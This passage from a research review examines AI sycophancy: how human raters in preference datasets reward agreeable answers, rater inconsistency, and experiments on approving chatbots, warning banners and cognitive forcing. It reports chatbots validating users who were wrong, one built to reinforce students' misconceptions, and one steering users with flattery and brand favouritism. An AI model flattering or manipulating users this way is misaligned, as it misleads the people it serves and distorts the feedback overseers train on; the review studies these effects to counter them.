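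Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded, even if raters favored agreement for good reasons. They trained no models on the labels they studied, so they did not test whether this happens.

### When only one answer was wrong to agree

The researchers also had the grader flag inappropriate agreement, where an answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The grader flagged preferred answers only slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

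Gaps this small mean that raters avoided undeserved agreement about as often as they would have by chance. If they had recognised it and disliked it, they would have kept choosing the other answer, and the gap would have been large and negative. From the published percentages, we can calculate how raters chose when exactly one answer in a pair was flagged. The same calculation works for inappropriate pushback, where an answer strongly challenges a correct claim.

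| Dataset | Avoided the answer that wrongly agreed | Avoided the answer that wrongly pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 42% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 45% | 74% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 61% |

In all three datasets, raters were better at avoiding undeserved contradiction than undeserved agreement, as we would expect from a response bias towards agreement. If we treat each choice as a verdict on whether to agree, the discrimination ability (d′) calculated from these shares is about 0.5 for Chatbot Arena, 0.3 for Community Alignment and almost zero for HH-RLHF. A prompt that only made raters warier of agreement would make them better at avoiding undeserved agreement but somewhat worse at avoiding undeserved contradiction.

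These estimates are rough, partly because raters may have had other reasons for their choices. An answer that wrongly agrees might also be more thorough, and one that attacks a correct statement may be poor in other ways. The grader can also be wrong. It matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items, but it agreed less well with two other AI graders on real preference data, where any two of the three gave the same verdict on inappropriate agreement for 71% to 78% of answers. All three did find that preferred answers were more agreeable overall in every dataset. Random grading errors can't explain the difference between the table's columns, because they would pull all six figures towards 50%, but a tendency to mistake friendliness for undeserved agreement could.

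In many pairs, raters also had no better answer to choose. In a sample from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the main grader flagged 42% of answers for inappropriate agreement but flagged exactly one answer in only about 17% of pairs, which means both answers were flagged in roughly a third of pairs. The other two graders flagged fewer answers, 31% and 32%, so the true share of pairs with two faulty answers may be lower. However carefully raters think, they can't reward a correction that neither answer contains. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding answers that are polite, truthful and of high quality without being sycophantic, which would at least give careful raters a better option.

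### Why the rating instructions may not explain the contrast

Community Alignment has the smallest gap, possibly because it focuses on people's values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the rating procedure contributes, and they recommend more representative groups of raters and more diverse samples. But the datasets differ in too many ways to show which change would help.

The datasets contained different kinds of conversations. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples contained a factual claim and 13% a moral or interpersonal one, compared with 59% and 30% in Community Alignment. Comparing claims of the same kind, as in the table above, removes some of this difference. Language doesn't seem to be responsible, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points. But the datasets also differed in their raters, answers, number of options and instructions. In Chatbot Arena,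 the two answers usually come from different models, so voters may sometimes choose an agreeable answer because the model that wrote it is better.

Community Alignment's small average also combines opposite tendencies. Among its American participants, preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones when the user had made an invalid factual claim (+10.1 points), and less agreeable when the user had made a contested claim about themselves (−14.2). Each figure comes from roughly a hundred choices, so neither is precise. Still, the first casts doubt on whether this procedure protects against the error about the colour of the sun. A test of the instructions' effect would need to show similar people the same pairs and change only the wording of the instructions.

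### Raters who contradict themselves

Another kind of audit checks whether raters are consistent with themselves, so it doesn't require known correct ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PRISM, in which people scored how much they liked AI answers, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful requests to an AI were. Both datasets use scores out of 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

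By this measure, the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs and the typical PluriHarms rater on 37%. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the software matched prompts, and similar prompts can receive answers of very different quality. A rater who gives a good answer 90 and a bad one 40 is rating correctly, even if the prompts are similar.

The researchers therefore looked more closely at 44 PRISM cases in which someone had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt differently on separate occasions. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted these cases into four types:

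| Type of response | Cases | Example | Could more thought repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Not for greetings, but perhaps for factual answers |
| Constructed preference: the rater makes one up on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Only partly, since the rater also needs to know what counts |
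| Measurement artefact: the task or the reading went wrong | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | Yes, if the rater had not read it properly |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Yes, it may settle |

Ghafouri and colleagues expect deliberation to help with the last type. For the others, they recommend discarding or discounting non-attitudes, asking better questions where people construct their preferences, and fixing tasks that cause confusion.

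They may be too pessimistic about some of the non-attitudes. Eighteen of the 25 involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk, where a random score is unlikely to mislead anyone about facts. The other seven involved factual questions. One person scored an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) at 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. The answer was correct both times, which seems to give this person a basis for a preference. Carelessness is at least as likely an explanation as a non-attitude, and a reminder might have helped. Even if more thought could fix all seven, along with the artefacts and the unsettled preference, that would be 12 of the 44 cases.

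The researchers reject inattention as a full explanation because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. But someone can pass an attention check and lose focus later. The classification also relies on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content, so it can't show what raters were thinking. Since the researchers examined only inconsistent cases, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

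PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that meant much the same thing but were worded differently. In 17% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. On average, raters scored the first version 15 points higher. For the other two pairs, the averages were almost identical, so individual inconsistencies largely cancelled out.

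### What filtering out inconsistent raters changed

Ghafouri and colleagues used a third measure to test whether inconsistency affects the labels a developer would use. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm. They then divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored requests on the same theme similarly.

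They report that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points. The 13.2 points is the difference between the more consistent half of raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

The verdicts come from simulations in which five raters scored each request, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with sampling from all raters, sampling only consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 requests, and sampling only inconsistent raters reversed it on 11. PluriHarms contains 150 requests, so the 18.6% seems to combine both counts. Filtering out inconsistent raters would alone have reversed the verdict on about 11% of requests.

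Nobody knows the right harm score, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a correction. A rater with good judgment could even do worse on the consistency measure. One question about privacy may be harmless and another dangerous, and a rater who sees the difference will give more varied scores within the theme than one who marks every privacy question as harmful. The result shows that a developer's choice of raters can change the labels, but not that the consistent raters were more accurate.

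Age, education, politics and other personal characteristics barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, so developers can't screen for inconsistency with a questionnaire. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater a small share of items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. Developers could also use these repeats to check cheaply whether an accuracy prompt makes raters more consistent, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

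### What raters say they value and what they reward

An accuracy prompt assumes that people who are reminded of a value will apply it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested part of that assumption with the PRISM dataset. Before their conversations, 1,396 participants rated how important seven qualities were in an AI's answers. Being factual and informative averaged 89 out of 100, just behind helpfulness at 90, so most participants already valued accuracy. They then scored 29,347 answers, usually seeing several models' replies to the same prompt.

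The researchers looked for text features that might indicate each quality, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for factual and informative answers. People who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably give more weight to its text features. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But they did give relatively higher scores to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality, an effect of about 0.9 points.

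So stated priorities did correspond to participants' impressions of the answers, more than to countable features. Length, which the survey never mentioned, had a much larger effect. An answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, even after allowing for the prompt, the model and the other features. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative.

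That last finding suggests a risk in reminding raters about accuracy. They may then look for the answer that seems more factual, and if length helps make an answer seem factual, they could choose a long, confident falsehood over a short correction. This is a conjecture, because Chen and colleagues did not check which answers were true, and longer answers may well contain more correct information. A trial of accuracy prompts could test it by including some false answers that are longer than the true ones and some that are shorter.

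More specific statements predicted behaviour better. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. The software that detected these requests missed most of them, and people who complain about length may simply differ from those who don't. Even so, an instruction such as "do not choose an answer because it is longer" might change choices more than a general appeal to accuracy.

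### The conditions that raters work under

Public datasets often include timestamps but usually don't record raters' workload, breaks or the material they saw earlier. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit of whether such conditions change what raters reward. The worry is that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer quick, strong emotional validation. The strain could come from distressing conversations they rate, or carry over from labeling violent or abusive material.

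The paper sets out the mechanism, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no direct evidence from preference raters. It acknowledges that most of what is publicly known about strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation. For now, it is a reason to keep better records. A developer who presented pairs in random order could already use timestamps to check whether raters favour agreeing answers more often late in a shift.

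### What a recorded choice leaves out

People may choose an answer that wrongly agrees with the user because they were not paying attention, did not know enough to spot the error, or preferred the kinder answer. The data look the same in each case, so auditors can count how often people choose such answers but not how often they noticed the error.

Sharma and colleagues could examine this distinction in a reward model because it can score the same answers again under different instructions. Claude 2's reward model, trained partly on human choices, sometimes scored answers that agreed with the user above truthful ones. When the researchers began each conversation with a request for truthful answers that ignored the user's false beliefs, the answers the model scored highest, from sets of up to 32 drafts, were less sycophantic. The request contained no facts about the topic, so the model must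 already have had some ability to tell the answers apart. Human raters may also have knowledge they don't use, but these datasets don't record how the same person would choose with and without such a request.

PRISM comes closest to recording what raters noticed. After each conversation, participants rated how factual their chosen answer was. If researchers fact-checked those answers, a high rating on a false answer would suggest that the rater missed the error, while a low rating would suggest that the rater had doubts but chose it anyway. However, participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have convinced themselves that the answer they liked was true.

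## Experiments on why people approve of agreeable AI answers, and whether warnings change it

Preference datasets can't show whether people who approved of undeserved agreement didn't notice it was undeserved or liked being agreed with. Experimenters can learn more by setting how agreeable an assistant is, asking people what they thought of it, and warning some of them beforehand. A warning should help people who would otherwise miss undeserved agreement more than people who know they are getting it and enjoy it.

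People who miss the problem with an agreeable answer may still notice that it agrees with them. For example, someone who blames their sister for a quarrel will see that the assistant has taken their side, but may think it judged the case correctly.

### Advice about real and imagined quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 804 and 801 participants imagined being the person in one of four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. In all four, Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Each participant read one reply that either approved of the behaviour or, like the Reddit readers, disapproved of it.

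In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to approve of the person's actions or not to. The approving version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

The table shows how much difference approval made, on scales from 1 to 7. "Repair" means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour.

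| | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Imagined conflict (second experiment) | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right people felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the first experiment, participants' average rating of how right they felt rose from about 3.3 to 5.3, or from mostly wrong to mostly right. They also trusted the approving source more. A developer who collected only the quality ratings would have concluded that the approving replies were better.

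Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, reports that participants called the approving and disapproving AI objective at the same rate. It infers that they couldn't tell when the AI was being too agreeable. In their comments, participants often described the approving models as "fair" or "honest". These are good reasons to think that people did not hold the agreement against the AI, but they don't show that people overlooked it, because someone who believed the approval was deserved would notice it and still call the AI objective.

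The experiments also don't show whether people liked approval or disliked disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants in their tests often read neutral replies as implicit approval. Some of the difference in quality ratings may therefore come from annoyance at criticism.

A friendly manner does not seem to explain the ratings. In the first experiment, the researchers also made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on rated quality or on how right people felt. In the second, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was a person rated the reply 0.64 points higher for quality and trusted the writer more, but the reply influenced both groups just as much.

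### Choosing the assistant that understands

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a neutral assistant with a sycophantic one, which affirmed the user's views, and a challenging one, which questioned them. To produce the neutral replies, the researchers had GPT-4o write without instructions about taking sides, then used a second pass to remove any validating language.

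In the last of the five studies, 500 Americans described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each of the three assistants, which were labelled only as Models A, B and C and presented in random order. Participants then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two were chosen 25% and 20% of the time, but it doesn't show which assistant had which share.

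People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective.

This is the most direct evidence that people approve of agreeable answers because they like them. Participants had just talked to all three assistants, so they could compare the sycophantic one with the others, and the reasons they gave for choosing it were mostly not about the quality of its advice. But people don't always know why they prefer something, as the studies of jam and posters showed. Asking "Which would you most want to continue talking to?" also encourages people to choose pleasant company,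 and raters might choose differently if asked which assistant gave sounder advice.

An earlier study in the same series suggests that the wording would matter. After discussing a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant, 391 people rated the support they had received. The sycophantic assistant scored higher for emotional support (d = 0.54), for "esteem support", meaning validation and recognition of the person's strengths (d = 0.73), and for giving them certainty (d = 0.39). For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was close to zero (d = 0.07). If a developer asked for one overall score, the sycophantic assistant would benefit from the comfort it gave. On a separate score for information, it would have almost no advantage but also no penalty, so separate scores might remove a reward for sycophancy without rewarding candour.

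Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 people to test whether people tire of constant affirmation. A control group talked to no AI, and the rest had 12 conversations with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering. Those with the sycophantic assistant felt better understood from the start, and the feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral assistant. They also found the conversations more helpful. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), an effect that rating a single conversation would not capture.

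### Users who can't see the mistake

In a technical task, approval of agreeable answers looks more like a failure to notice a problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with limited knowledge of machine learning to find the faults in two small models, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but one was built to validate them and the other to correct them. When a student had no misconception, the two were meant to behave alike.

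Students performed significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot. The researchers counted over-reliance on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with it, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. Yet 71% of the students said they noticed no difference, and on average they rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

With only 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest preference either way. Still, its results differ from those of the studies of personal advice, where people rated the sycophantic assistant higher. Here, students rated it neither higher for agreeing with them nor lower for misleading them. An accuracy prompt would probably not have changed their ratings, because they were already trying to fix the models and didn't know enough to recognise bad advice.

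Some users do catch sycophancy by testing the chatbot. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user deliberately suggested weak business ideas and found that the chatbot supported them all. Others put the same request to a rival chatbot, watched for answers that changed with the phrasing of the question, or pretended to be a different person.

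Each of these tests requires either a second answer to compare or something the user already knows. A rater who sees one opinionated message and two replies may have neither, since both replies can favor the same side. A developer could provide a comparison by also showing the rater how the assistant answered a user with the opposite opinion.

Some people who notice an AI's sycophancy want it anyway. Noshin and colleagues describe users dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation who sought affirming replies. The study can't show how common this is, because people who post about sycophancy are not typical users.

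### The accuracy-first assistant

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personalities. The baseline had no special instructions. The objective version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The softly sycophantic version acknowledged the user's view before raising any concerns, and the strongly sycophantic version put agreement first, even at the expense of the facts.

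The researchers first tested the four versions without human participants. All four answered 53% to 54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly, but their results differed on a set of questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Respect, compared with objective version | Satisfaction, compared with objective version |
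|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | | |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Softly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also trusted the objective version less than the baseline, by 0.52 points. The table doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because its accuracy figures and ratings come from different tasks. The participants who gave the ratings discussed whether governments should ban single-use plastics, whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, and whether a four-day working week should become standard. These questions have no answer key, and the participants never saw the factual test. They gave lower ratings to an assistant that was more willing to argue with them. Naveed and Fain caution that their results do not mean participants knowingly preferred incorrect answers, and that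 the study can't show directly whether users would prefer less accurate ones.

The sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the baseline. The baseline may already have been agreeable enough, since it matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three tests. Approval may rise as an assistant becomes less argumentative and then level off. If so, training on ratings would move an accuracy-first assistant towards ordinary agreeableness but would not by itself move it much further. The GPT-4o update is a reason for caution, because the users who tried it before launch seemed to like a model that proved more sycophantic than its predecessor. The policy discussions also had only about 50 people per version, so a small advantage for extra flattery could easily have gone undetected.

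The instructions changed both how much the assistant agreed and how it spoke, so either could explain the low ratings. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style made little difference, which suggests that agreement matters more. But they compared human-like and machine-like replies, not gentle and blunt criticism. If people dislike only the bluntness, developers could win their approval with an assistant that corrects them tactfully, without changing the raters.

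In a second study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on their own emails. People who used the objective version added more words than those who used the softly sycophantic one, but another AI model's quality grades for the finished emails did not differ significantly. On easy tasks like these, the objective version's independence may have had no benefit that users could see.

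### A warning above the chat

If people approve of sycophancy because they fail to spot it, telling them about it should lower their approval. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). As in the earlier live chat, each participant discussed a conflict from their own life with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

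The four groups differed only in the banner above the conversation. The first saw no banner. The second saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI and not a human. The third saw a notice that it was an AI, followed by the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence saying that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

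The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table shows the effects of the two warnings compared with no banner, in standard deviations (d).

| Measure | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
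| Perceived quality of its replies | Not significant | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | Not significant | Not significant |
| How right people felt | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic AI without reliably reducing its influence on them, but the two effects were similar in size. The fuller warning changed how right people felt by −0.09, which was not statistically significant, and the AI's perceived objectivity by −0.11, which was. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to say that a warning made no meaningful difference only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For how right people felt, the intervals for both warnings extended to an improvement of about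 0.2, so a small benefit remains possible.

Even so, the benefit would be small compared with the problem. In the live chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an approving chatbot raised people's sense of being right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations and their ratings of its quality by roughly 0.3, judging by the published confidence intervals. The fuller warning therefore offset about two-fifths of the increase in quality ratings but only about a seventh of the increase in people's sense of being right. These fractions are rough because they combine two experiments and because the unsympathetic chatbot in the first one actively disapproved.

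The researchers offer three possible explanations for the weak influence of the warnings. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, which the banners didn't change. People may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Or a warning may make people think they understand the system well enough to rely on it safely. The first explanation fits the reasons people gave for choosing the sycophantic assistant, but all three could be true, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate them. The banners also didn't require readers to do anything, whereas some designs make people think before they accept an AI's advice.

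### Warnings in political conversations

Warnings have had a similar result in political discussions with AI. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) found that warning labels did not reduce sycophantic AI's ability to make people overconfident in their beliefs.

An experiment by Rathje and colleagues suggests a reason. PsyPost reports that participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extreme and confident opinions, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. A warning that a chatbot flatters its users doesn't supply the facts it left out, so a reader can discount the compliments and still see only one side of the evidence. Someone rating a political answer would have the same difficulty, and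 a list of the main arguments on each side might help them more than a warning.

People may sometimes be right to approve of a sycophantic assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary language model was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people's choices less polarised on average, and more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened its effect on polarisation. A reply can both flatter and inform, so a high rating for a mildly flattering reply may be partly deserved. Raters need to reward the information but not the flattery, which is harder than rejecting the whole reply.

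### Why a lower rating could matter without a change of mind

The warnings were meant to protect users, and they mostly failed to do so. A developer collecting feedback has a different aim, because training uses the rating rather than the rater's private view of who was right in the quarrel. If a warning led people to rate undeserved agreement lower, the reward model would learn from the lower ratings even if those people were still just as convinced that they were right.

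The fuller warning lowered quality ratings by 0.14 standard deviations. If a sycophantic answer started 0.33 standard deviations ahead of an honest one, about the size of its advantage in the live chat, and each rating varied independently along a bell curve, the sycophantic answer would win about 59% of comparisons. Lowering only its rating by 0.14 would reduce that to about 55%. The reward model would still learn to prefer the sycophantic answer, but less strongly.

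This calculation assumes that the warning lowers the rating of the sycophantic answer but not the honest one. The experiment didn't test this, because every participant talked to the sycophantic chatbot. People might have given any chatbot with such a warning a lower rating. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so a warning that lowered both ratings by 0.14 would leave the sycophantic answer's win rate at 59%.

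A warning could also lower users' ratings of an assistant that is right to agree with them. To measure the warning's effect on feedback, researchers would need to show the banner above both kinds of assistant, in conflicts where the user was right and in ones where the user was wrong.

### Judging one's own quarrel and judging a stranger's

Participants in most of these experiments judged replies about their own quarrels, opinions or work, which makes them good stand-ins for people who click thumbs up or down in ChatGPT or vote in Chatbot Arena. Many paid raters read messages from strangers. The wish to feel understood should affect these raters less, because they have no relationship to protect and nothing to gain from hearing that the stranger behaved well.

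In the intermediate case of imagined conflicts, participants had no personal stake in the four Reddit dilemmas, but their ratings favored the approving replies at least as much as those of people discussing their own conflicts. The researchers had asked these participants to put themselves in the user's place. If a developer tells paid raters to do the same so that they consider the user's needs, the raters may also adopt the user's reasons for wanting approval.

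Reddit readers, who were outsiders to the same dilemmas, had judged the person to be in the wrong. The researchers picked dilemmas with that verdict, so this doesn't show how often outsiders judge such cases correctly. Outsiders also have only the user's side of the story, so if the user leaves out an insult or an apology, they can't discover it by thinking more carefully.

Warnings might work better on people who rate someone else's conversation than on people who rate their own. If people think that flattery sways only others, they should find it easy to believe that a chatbot is flattering a stranger. Researchers could test this by having three groups rate the same replies: the people who wrote the original messages, raters told to imagine they wrote the messages, and raters told to judge as outsiders. Half of each group would see a warning. If the warning lowered ratings of undeserved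 agreement only among the outsiders, a developer could use it with paid raters but would still need another remedy for the ratings that users give their own conversations.

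## Experiments that make people think before accepting AI advice

Cognitive forcing changes what people must do before they see or accept a machine's advice, which makes it harder to ignore than a banner above a chat. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon. Designers of AI tools can make people answer before seeing the advice, wait for it to appear, ask for it, or say why it might be wrong.

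People who answer before seeing the AI's advice will notice if it disagrees with them, and may want to know why. If they have to wait for the advice, they may form a guess to compare with it. Showing the advice only on request is a milder measure, based on the hope that people read advice more carefully when they chose to see it. Having people say why the advice might be wrong directs their attention to its weak points.

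### Taking the carbohydrate off the plate

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the first three designs on 199 MTurk workers. For each photograph of a meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate.

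Some workers had no AI, and others saw its suggestion immediately. Depending on the forcing design, the remaining workers saw the suggestion only after clicking a button, making a decision that they could then revise, or waiting 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. The table shows how well workers chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
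|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published figures imply that people accepted about 72% of correct suggestions when the suggestions appeared immediately and 67% with forcing. Because most suggestions were correct, this small loss cancelled most of the large gain on the wrong ones. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy by two or three percentage points.

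Forcing seems to have made people both more discerning and more suspicious. By a rough calculation from these rates, their ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, while their tendency to accept suggestions weakened (c moved from −0.47 to −0.20). They were still poor at spotting bad advice.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

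### Who benefited and who objected

On average, people were slightly less keen to use the forcing designs often (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5) and trusted the AI's suggestions slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but neither difference was significant. There is stronger evidence of dislike in the correlations, which show that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked least and trusted least. Doing well may have partly caused the lower trust, since anyone who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

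Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into halves by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of the upper half who got the whole swap right from 2% to 11%. The lower half's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Forcing helped the two halves more equally on the simpler task of finding the ingredient to remove, adding 21 percentage points in the upper half and 17 in the lower.

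Among people who enjoyed thinking, being forced to think before accepting the AI's advice lowered their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44 and their trust in it from 3.89 to 3.56. It had no significant effect on either rating in the other group. If raters responded the same way, a developer could get the most complaints from the people whose work had improved the most.

### Later tests in other tasks

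Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested exercises similar to asking people why the advice might be wrong. In their experiment, 214 people used an AI that proposed a plan for a writing task and then produced a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some had to do both. A control group did neither.

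The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort, but people thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Combining the two questions may have been useless or even harmful, so a longer list of questions may not produce more careful ratings.

Withholding part of an explanation is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations of the AI's suggestions reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of this research that showing the complete solution worked even better. When people can easily check a full solution, hiding part of it may only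 make checking harder.

In a more serious setting, the same review reports, Vejandla and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to make decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, with recommendations from a biased AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

One possible reason is that bias is hard to see in a single case. If an AI recommends calling the police more often for one group of patients than for another, each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. Thinking harder about one case would not expose the bias, nor would it expose sycophancy that is visible only when comparing the AI's answers to users with opposite opinions.

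Changing the form of the advice may work better in such cases. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or contact the police. When the biased AI flagged a risk instead of recommending what to do, people's decisions stayed unbiased.

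Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in conversation. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that, at ten points, used flattery, brand favouritism and other tactics designed to steer them. For some participants, an animated dog barked and displayed a warning when a monitoring program detected one of these tactics. Participants could dismiss the warning in one version, but had to write a reply before continuing in another.

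Without any intervention, people followed 71.7% of the steered suggestions. The warning they could dismiss reduced this to 53.7%. When people had to reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other two figures. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective, but it gives no sign that replying helped. People could also reply with a single word, which they can type without thinking.

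Following the chatbot's suggestions was not always a mistake, so some of the reduction could reflect general wariness rather than better judgment. The clearest mistake was choosing a hotel that the chatbot praised although it cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. Half the control group chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissible warning.

*Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give to language models, cites evidence that forcing people to think before accepting AI advice sometimes makes them defer to machines more. It also mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings. A rater who has to justify hundreds of choices a day could similarly start clicking through without thinking.

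### Lessons and calls for scepticism

A lesson is less demanding than a forcing design because people need it only once. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high school seniors either to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly, or to a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

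Students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the lesson did not significantly reduce this rate. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the lesson did make students more likely to reject correct recommendations.

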